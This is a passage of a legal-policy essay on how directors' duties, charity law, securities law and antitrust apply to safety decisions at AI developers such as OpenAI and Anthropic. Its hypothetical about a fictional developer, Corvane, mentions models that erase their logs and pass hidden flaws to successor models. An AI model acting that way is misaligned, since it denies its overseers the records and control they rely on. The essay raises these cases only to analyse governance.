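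To prove a breach of the mission-only rule, an attorney general would still need to show that a decision concerned safety or security and that directors considered money in making it. Directors can avoid putting their financial reasons in writing. An attorney general can demand documents that a stockholder would struggle to get, but she has limited staff and many other companies to watch, and she may prefer a negotiated promise to a risky trial.

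No charity controls Anthropic, so attorneys general's power over charities does not reach its directors. Latsonas describes attorneys general as overseeing public benefit corporations as well as nonprofits, but Delaware's PBC statute gives them no special role in enforcing directors' duty to balance competing interests. The Delaware attorney general can ask a court to revoke any corporation's charter for abuse of its powers, but that remedy is too drastic for a dispute over when to release a model.

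On 14 October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about safety incidents and safeguards. It is investigating possible breaches of the companies' duties to customers under consumer protection law, not breaches of fiduciary duty.

### Musk's late claim

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission as a donor. He had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years and accused Altman and Greg Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. His November 2024 complaint contained 26 claims, but he dropped the fraud claims just before trial. Fortune (2026) reported that only two claims went ahead, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, which alleged that the defendants had misused assets given for a charitable purpose. Musk wanted the court to reverse OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit structure.

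On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury in Oakland unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. Musk had sued in federal court in August 2024, so the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The cut-off date for the related claim against Microsoft was November 2021. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's finding and dismissed the claims.

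The jurors therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that they also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped. Musk called the result a technicality, and OpenAI's lead lawyer, Bill Savitt, called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. The outcome leaves open how much commercial activity a charity like OpenAI may pursue.

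Musk promised to appeal, but he normally cannot do so until the rest of the case, which is mainly about competition law, is finished. On 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment on the charity claims. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a later Chinese-language review, reported that the judge had not granted one and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. His company xAI has filed an appeal against OpenAI, but it concerns trade secrets. In July the judge appointed a mediator to try to settle everything outstanding. If Musk does appeal, the judge's ruling will matter more than the jury's, because an advisory verdict has "no standing" with a higher court, as the law professor Shari Diamond told Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026).

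The outcome is discouraging for anyone who hopes that donors will enforce a charity's mission. Musk could afford any lawyer, had co-founded the charity and had years of correspondence with the defendants, but he still lost because he sued too late. Suing in time is especially hard when a charity changes gradually, because each step can look too small to justify a lawsuit, and several years may pass before the steps add up to a change that does.

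### What injured people can claim

Directors owe no fiduciary duty to the people whom a model harms, even at a public benefit corporation (PBC), so those people cannot sue for breach of one. If they could, a board would have to defend each decision to millions of people with conflicting interests.

However, the victims can sue the company under ordinary injury law, and many have. OpenAI faces dozens of suits over suicides, mental health crises and violence, including a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. These plaintiffs generally have to prove that a defective product or a lack of reasonable care caused their injury. The National Law Review reports that OpenAI, in the consolidated California cases, describes ChatGPT as a "software-based service" and not a product. That classification could make strict product liability harder to apply.

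Directors and officers can also be personally liable for harm they cause themselves. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026 and wants to hold Altman personally liable for allegedly reckless and willful conduct. Delaware's business judgment rule and exculpation clauses would not protect him because the claim is based on his alleged conduct toward Floridians rather than his duties to OpenAI. An outside director who voted on a general policy would be much harder to hold liable than an executive who ran the product.

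Victims have one indirect route to the fiduciary claim. If a disaster bankrupts the company, a court-appointed trustee can usually take over the company's claims against former directors, and victims with unpaid judgments against the company share in any recovery as creditors. The trustee must still prove the same breach that a stockholder would.

### Suits to stop the loop

Florida's lawyers asked the judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The motion was still pending in November. On 14 October, eight more states sued in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical passages in the complaints.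 The states rely on consumer protection and public nuisance law, and most of their allegations concern harm to young users. *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (Geo News, 2026) reports that they also want an order stopping OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

Four advocacy groups went further on 12 November by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund filed the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) with Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Tyler Whitmer, one of their lawyers, had opposed OpenAI's restructuring. Recursive self-improvement is the first of five practices the groups call unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google,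 Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Athrappully's *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (2026) reports that they want the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their current best.

The advocacy groups suing AI companies do not rely on directors' duties. They sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful or unfair business practices and lets private plaintiffs seek an injunction if they lost money or property because of such a practice. The groups allege a public nuisance, unauthorized access to computers and a violation of the state's policy of developing frontier AI safely. They claim a loss because they diverted resources from other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in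 2023, so the groups have a reasonable chance of showing they have standing to sue.

No court has ruled on the allegations. The companies could argue that the legislature considered frontier AI and chose transparency rules over a ban, so a judge should not impose one. That argument is not conclusive, because California courts treat conduct as protected only if a statute permits it or bars the suit, and SB 53 does not plainly do either. But a judge would have to connect past incidents to future models, define "more capable", and decide whether to halt five companies while their foreign rivals continue. A narrower order, such as one requiring human approval of changes to training software, seems more likely than a freeze, though neither seems likely soon.

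If a judge granted an order against the loop, the directors would have to comply. Knowingly defying it would be disloyal under the *Massey* rule, and a stockholder could sue them for it.

### What the company told investors

The groups' complaint quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Disclosing such risks gives evidence to people who want to stop the company, but it also protects the company against claims by its investors.

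People who buy shares in a public offering can sue under section 11 of the federal Securities Act of 1933 if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out something needed to make it accurate. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has almost no defense, and its directors are also liable unless they investigated reasonably and had reason to believe, and did believe, that the statement was accurate. A Delaware exculpation clause does not protect directors from these claims. Directors may therefore run a greater risk by carelessly approving a false description of the company's safety controls than by carelessly approving the controls.

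Suppose Anthropic's prospectus had falsely stated that people approved every change to its training software, and the share price fell to $60 after the truth came out. Investors who had paid $83 and still held their shares could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion for all 980 million shares. The actual total would be lower, because many buyers would have sold earlier and the company could show that other news caused part of the fall.

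Investors must also show that their own shares came from the offering. Most of Anthropic's earlier stockholders could not sell at once, but employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings starting on the first day of trading. Someone who bought on the exchange that day may be unable to tell whether her shares came from the offering or from an earlier stockholder.

Buyers like her can use the general antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, which also covers later statements, including blog posts and interviews. They must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was, and that the falsehood caused their loss. A jury has found that Musk defrauded Twitter's stockholders when he cast doubt on his agreement to buy the company. Berg (2026) reports in *Musk Asks 9th Circ. To Toss Twitter Shareholder Fraud Verdict* that Musk asked an appeals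 court in November to overturn that verdict.

Vague assurances that a company takes safety seriously are rarely enough to support either claim. Specific statements, such as that the company completed a test or kept an approval gate, are much riskier for it. Because securities law punishes deception, a developer that accurately told investors exactly how recklessly it ran its research would face little risk of liability under that law, however dangerous the research was.

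### SpaceX and Texas

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *Elon Musk Drops Apple From AI Antitrust Suit, Keeps Aiming At OpenAI*, 2026) and listed its shares in June. It had moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so Texas law governs its directors' fiduciary duties.

Texas made suits against directors much harder to win in 2025. At a listed company, a stockholder must overcome a statutory business judgment rule and also prove that the breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's legal powers or a knowing violation of law. Gross negligence is not enough, even for a claim that seeks no damages. A board's conscious failure to monitor the company's research might count as intentional misconduct, but no Texas court is known to have decided the question.

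The statute also lets a listed company require derivative plaintiffs to hold up to 3 percent of its shares. Tesla, another of Musk's companies, adopted that maximum in 2025. If SpaceX's governing documents did the same, a plaintiff at its offering value of about $1.77 trillion would need

0.03 × $1.77 trillion ≈ $53 billion

of stock. An ordinary Delaware corporation such as Meta has no minimum holding at all. Federal securities law still applies to SpaceX, so its investors may find it easier to challenge what the directors said about xAI's models than what they did about them.

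### Enforcers compared

| Enforcer | Duty | What they must prove | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholders of a Delaware company | Care, loyalty and oversight | That the board cannot fairly decide whether to sue; for damages, usually disloyalty or bad faith | Damages paid to the company; injunction |
| PBC stockholders with 2%, or $2 million if listed | Balancing the three interests | That directors were uninformed or conflicted, or the decision absurd | Declaration or order to reconsider |
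| SpaceX stockholders | Directors' duties under Texas law | Fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or knowing illegality | Damages paid to the company; injunction |
| Delaware and California attorneys general | OpenAI's charitable mission | Departure from the mission or the 2025 conditions | Court orders; recovery of charitable assets |
| Donors such as Musk | Charitable trust | A right to sue, a breach and a claim brought in time | Return of assets to the charity |
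| Investors misled about safety | Honest disclosure | A material falsehood; outside a public offering, also knowledge or recklessness | Damages paid to investors |
| Injured people | Injury and product law, not directors' duties | A defect or lack of care that caused the harm | Damages, usually from the company |
| Other states and advocacy groups | Consumer protection, nuisance and unfair competition law | An unlawful or unfair practice; private groups also need a loss of their own | Injunction; penalties for states |

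## Which duty prevails when safety and business conflict?

Which duty prevails depends on the company's legal form. An ordinary board must put its stockholders' long-run interests first, while Anthropic's board may put either safety or profit first after weighing both. On safety and security matters, OpenAI's board must consider only the mission. None of these boards may knowingly have the company break the law.

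Sometimes safety and profit require the same decision. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it expects the market to reward safe AI. But the company also told them that the returns on its safety spending are unclear, so its directors may have to choose between safety and profit.

### Delaying a model that its predecessor built

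In September 2026, two AI developers with similar safety concerns made opposite release decisions. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress. Anthropic said his call concerned future models that could fully automate AI research, not current ones. The week after that release, OpenAI held back a new model after it performed poorly in safety evaluations, as Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* identifies the OpenAI model as GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October.

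On the known facts, both decisions were lawful. OpenAI's directors could not weigh lost sales against the poor results, so they had to accept a delay unless they thought the mission itself needed a prompt release. Anthropic's directors could consider revenue. More than 80 percent of one recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A delay would not lose all of that revenue, because customers could keep using the older models.

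A model that its predecessor largely built carries an extra risk. Anthropic's prospectus warns that models could reproduce their flaws in later ones, where people would struggle to find or fix them, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes. Suppose the new model at Corvane, the hypothetical developer, has a hidden flaw, and each later model has an 80 percent chance of inheriting it from the one before. If nobody ever finds the flaw, the expected number of flawed models is

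1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5.

A delay that lets engineers find the flaw now therefore spares Corvane five flawed models on average, not one. If Corvane is an ordinary corporation, its directors can consider all five, because they are the company's own future products. The directors must learn what the tests show, and may then delay or release the model, whichever they honestly think is better for the company. They may not delay it if they believe stockholders will lose on balance.

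If Corvane is a public benefit corporation (PBC) like Anthropic, its directors may delay the model even then, but they must consider the stockholders' loss. They may instead release it after considering how the flaw could harm outsiders. If Corvane had OpenAI's charter, they could consider lost revenue only as far as it affected the mission. The rules are clear from statutes, charters and past cases, but applying them to inherited flaws is an inference, since no court is known to have considered one.

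Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that a board should ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before it approves a launch. The directors would see which computing bills continue, what the company owes its customers, and what happens to cash and pay. This would help Anthropic's directors show that they had informed themselves. OpenAI's directors could use the same figures to check that the company would survive to pursue its mission, but not to protect the quarter's profits.

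A company can also delay a model before its main training run begins. Anthropic has moved the start of that run for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its security by then. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic's shares were up about 10 percent on the day it announced the delay. One day's share price is weak evidence, but a stockholder who sued would struggle to show that the delay had hurt the company.

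### Stopping the loop alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. Each developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training.

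On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he also promised that the company would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not give in to business or political pressure, Hindustan Times reported.

The prospectus, however, warns that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that do not adopt them, and describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier. thezvi takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not pace the frontier by itself.

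Anthropic's pledge and its prospectus can be reconciled, though not easily. The pledge is about whether Anthropic's own models are safe, while the prospectus is about how moving more slowly than its rivals could hurt its business. In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The pledge would conflict with Anthropic's business interests if the company lacked confidence in its next model while its rivals kept releasing theirs, because it would have to wait, and waiting could badly damage the business. The pledge would be hard to enforce, because Anthropic decides how much confidence is enough.

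So far Anthropic has slowed self-improvement only slightly, by waiting 14 days before a new frontier model may help improve later ones. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically, that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Six waits of the 60 to 90 days he recommends for the industry might add 360 to 540 days, but six waits of 14 days would add only 84. Even these totals overstate the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Amodei calls the 14 days a first small step and may lengthen them.

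An ordinary board could halt the self-improvement loop for a few weeks to fix a security problem and easily defend the decision as good for the company. A year's halt while rivals continued would be much harder to defend, unless the directors believed that carrying on would probably ruin the company. Anthropic's board may order either halt, but the law does not require it to. OpenAI's directors must halt the loop if they conclude that the mission requires it, assuming the loop counts as a safety issue, which it very probably does. These conclusions are all inferences from the general rules.

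OpenAI has shown that a company can pause on its own. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", as it wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*.

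### Would a worse company take the lead?

The usual argument against a company stopping alone is that less careful rivals would take the lead. Directors of any AI company may rely on this argument if they are informed and sincere. Whether it is correct depends on how much more dangerous those rivals would become.

Suppose Corvane's research has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and its only serious rival's has an independent 4 percent chance. If both continue, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

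1 − (0.98 × 0.96) ≈ 5.9 percent.

If Corvane stops, its own 2 percent risk disappears. Stopping therefore makes the public less safe only if the rival's risk rises from 4 percent to more than 5.9 percent, an increase of nearly half. The fact that the rival is twice as dangerous as Corvane is not by itself a reason for Corvane to continue.

The rival's risk could rise that much if Corvane stopped, because the rival might hire Corvane's engineers, win its customers and no longer have a careful competitor to imitate. Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top", in which a company attracts staff with good safety practices and others copy them to keep up. But he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field, and that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. The rival might also feel less hurried without Corvane and become safer.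 In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's approach encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety.

Every developer can make the same argument about the others. If the directors of five companies each believe that theirs is the most careful, at least four are wrong, and all five continue development. A board that takes the argument seriously should ask for evidence about its rivals' safety practices and an estimate of how they would respond to a halt.

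Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and another officer normally decide whether the company's risk assessments are adequate. But Sharma notes that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report if a plan relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to risks that other developers already create. This lets the trustees withhold consent, which they cannot do for most decisions.

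The approval rule is part of the scaling policy, so the board can weaken or remove it after consulting the trust. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's safety law, SB 53. If the rule appears only in the scaling policy, breaking it may not violate that law.

### What rivals may agree

Competitors could avoid this problem by slowing down together, but such an agreement may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If the leading developers agreed not to release better models for six months, they would be restricting what customers could buy. Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

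A safety motive is not enough to justify an agreement among competitors to limit competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden engineers to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected the defense because an industry cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The European Commission took a similar view of agreements to hold back technology in 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

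It is settled that directors who knowingly approve an illegal agreement are disloyal under the *Massey* rule, and that neither the PBC statute nor OpenAI's mission makes an exception. The law is less clear on whether a particular AI safety agreement would be illegal.

A company may decide on its own to slow down, and rivals may lobby together for a law that slows them all. Rivals may usually also share safety research and develop common tests, though courts judge such cooperation by its effect on competition. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" while legislators catch up. An agreement on how to test whether a model deceives its users carries much less legal risk than an agreement on when to release a model.

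OpenAI's proposal for shared standards is harder to classify. Under it, developers would pass each capability threshold only after showing that they had sufficient safeguards. A judge might see this as a product safety standard or as a limit on how good the product may become. Congress could remove the doubt by exempting such agreements from antitrust law, or by ordering every developer to wait, which would make an agreement unnecessary. But President Trump has rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

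### A bid at twice the market price

Suppose a larger technology company offers $200 a share for Anthropic, about twice the stock's price of $101.10 when Amodei announced the 14-day wait. The bidder plans to abolish that wait and disband most of the safety staff.

The law is settled for an ordinary corporation. Its directors could refuse the offer if, after a proper investigation, they believed that the company was worth more or would do better by staying independent. They would have to justify any takeover defenses they used. If they decided to sell for cash, *Revlon* would require them to get the best price, so they could not accept a lower offer of $190 from a more careful buyer.

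But the bidder would need about $3.6 trillion, counting employees' stock options and restricted shares, and would almost certainly pay largely in its own shares. Delaware judges generally do not apply the best-price rule when stockholders receive shares in a company that nobody controls, because those stockholders keep a stake in the company's future. An ordinary board could then choose the more careful partner for the sake of the combined company's long-term value.

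Anthropic's directors have more freedom. They must seriously consider what the offer is worth to stockholders, but may reject it because of how the buyer would affect the public. They could probably also accept $190 in cash from the more careful buyer, because the statute requires them to balance interests and contains no exception for a sale. No Delaware court is known to have decided whether this balancing requirement displaces *Revlon*. A merger would need approval from the board, whose majority the trust elects, and from the stockholders, whose votes the founders control. Each founder's shares would roughly double in value, so the directors should ask whether the founders had been promised anything that other stockholders would not receive.

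A bid for OpenAI that threatened the Safety and Security Committee would almost certainly raise a safety issue, and the directors could not count the price in its favor. They would have to balance the usual interests if the bid did not affect the company's safety arrangements. The OpenAI Foundation, as a charity, would separately have to decide whether giving up control served its mission. The money might pay for much charitable work, but the attorneys general could go to court if they thought the Foundation was abandoning its purpose.

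### Joining a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a rival and start helping it if the rival shares OpenAI's values, is safety-conscious, and is close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. The promise was still in the Charter in October 2025, but it was not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

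Suppose OpenAI's directors conclude that Anthropic meets those conditions. The Charter alone probably does not create a legal duty to help Anthropic. If the directors sincerely think that continued competition is the main danger, the decision concerns safety, and they can give up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. They might even have to, if they believe that this is best for the mission. If they wanted to help for a reason unrelated to safety, they would have to give stockholders' interests real weight, and giving away the company's technology would be very hard to defend.

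Directors of an ordinary corporation could make such a gift only if they expected it to benefit their own stockholders. Anthropic's directors could consider the wider benefits, but Anthropic is not known to have made a similar promise.

Antitrust law restricts how OpenAI could keep its Charter promise. It could stop training frontier models and publish its safety research without anyone's permission. A contract in which OpenAI agreed to leave the market to Anthropic would carry much greater legal risk, and the government could challenge a merger that substantially reduced competition. The promise also fits awkwardly with OpenAI's current support for an industry where many companies can succeed instead of a race with a single winner. A director applying the Charter would have to decide whether that newer view was a good reason to keep competing.

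### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest public case of one of these companies suffering commercially for its stated purpose. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

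Anthropic's main Pentagon contract, from 2025, was worth up to $200 million, little more than a day's revenue at the company's rate in the third quarter of 2026. The designation could cost far more, because it can keep military contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work and may make other customers nervous. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that investors might value the shares less because Anthropic was a PBC. The stock opened 34 percent above its offering price, so no discount was obvious, though the price later dipped below $83 for a time.

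Two courts have reached opposite results under different statutes. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one supply chain risk designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, two to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

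A developer that can correct or restrict its model after delivery can respond when the model misbehaves, but since the appeals ruling, it may lose government customers because of that ability. A safety-minded board would have to weigh that loss when deciding how much control to keep.

The designation restricts who may buy from Anthropic but does not order it to sell, so its directors can refuse the disputed uses without breaking the law. They can also challenge the designation in court without being disloyal. If the government validly ordered the company to supply the military, the directors would have to comply unless a court suspended the order, even though Amodei has promised not to give in to political pressure.

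An ordinary board could refuse the same contract if it believed that accepting would drive away staff and customers, but not purely on principle while expecting stockholders to lose money. Anthropic's board could refuse on principle because the statute allows it to put the company's purpose first after considering the cost to stockholders. No stockholder is known to have challenged the refusal, so no court has ruled on it. The refusal may also have been good business, since it probably impressed some recruits and customers, and outsiders cannot tell whether the directors expected it to help or hurt stockholders.

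OpenAI's directors would first have to classify the decision as a safety or business matter. The use of a model in autonomous weapons looks like a safety issue, because a malfunction could kill people. Mass surveillance is less clear, because the model might work as intended and still do harm. If the directors treated it as an ordinary sales decision, they could weigh the contract's value against the harm.

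### Which interest should come first?

The argument for putting stockholders first, within the law, is that directors then have one goal that investors can check, and elected legislators decide how much danger the public must accept. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, gives a good reason to leave that decision to legislators, though he does not defend stockholder primacy. He questions whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow.

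However, stockholder primacy protects the public only as well as other laws do, and no American statute yet requires a person to approve each step of the self-improvement loop. Lawsuits can't make up for this, because a catastrophe could cost far more than a company can pay. Amodei wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but he doesn't think liability is enough to ensure safety.

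Balancing lets directors respond to dangers that no legislator foresaw, which is valuable when a model may be only weeks old, but it also lets them justify almost anything. Wang and Soni report that in a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. The statute gives a judge no way to decide whether a fair balance is 6 percent or 20 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) notes that Anthropic's prospectus gives investors no assurance that the company will achieve its purpose.

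The trust is supposed to make up for this, but few outsiders can make it do so. According to Sharma, outside stockholders can enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year. The trustees, the company and the founders' company have their own rights to enforce it.

OpenAI's rule is better suited to decisions in which outsiders bear most of the danger, because directors who may not count the profit from a release cannot let it outweigh a small chance of an enormous disaster. But a sincere director can still persuade herself to rush if she believes that humanity needs her company to win. The rule, which is in OpenAI's charter, also binds no other developer. OpenAI complains that it often makes serious safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

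Some legal scholars would instead give directors a new duty to the public. In *Misalignment* (2016), the law professor Steven Schwarcz proposed a "public governance duty" for managers of financial firms whose failure could damage the whole economy. These managers would have to consider both investors' returns and the harm their risk-taking might do to the financial system. Frontier developers resemble such firms because their investors collect the gains from a risk while others suffer most of the losses.

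If everyone a model might harm could sue, the duty would be unworkable. A narrower version could cover only catastrophic risk, let only an attorney general or regulator enforce it, and penalize directors who knowingly or very carelessly ignored the danger. If Corvane's board read that its models were erasing their logs and let them continue, the regulator could sue without owning shares or waiting for the company to lose money. The main difficulty is that judges would have to decide how much risk was too much, often after a disaster had made the answer look obvious. Directors might respond by refusing useful projects or by commissioning reports mainly to protect themselves.

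A specific statute would probably work better for the self-improvement loop than any change to fiduciary duty. If Congress required a person to approve every change to the software that trains frontier models, the directors of Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI would all have to comply, whatever their other duties. Their American competitors would face the same burden, so nobody would need an agreement that might break antitrust law. The statute would not bind developers that operate entirely abroad, and Congress could choose the wrong safeguard. A narrow duty to the public would still be useful for dangers that no statute covers.
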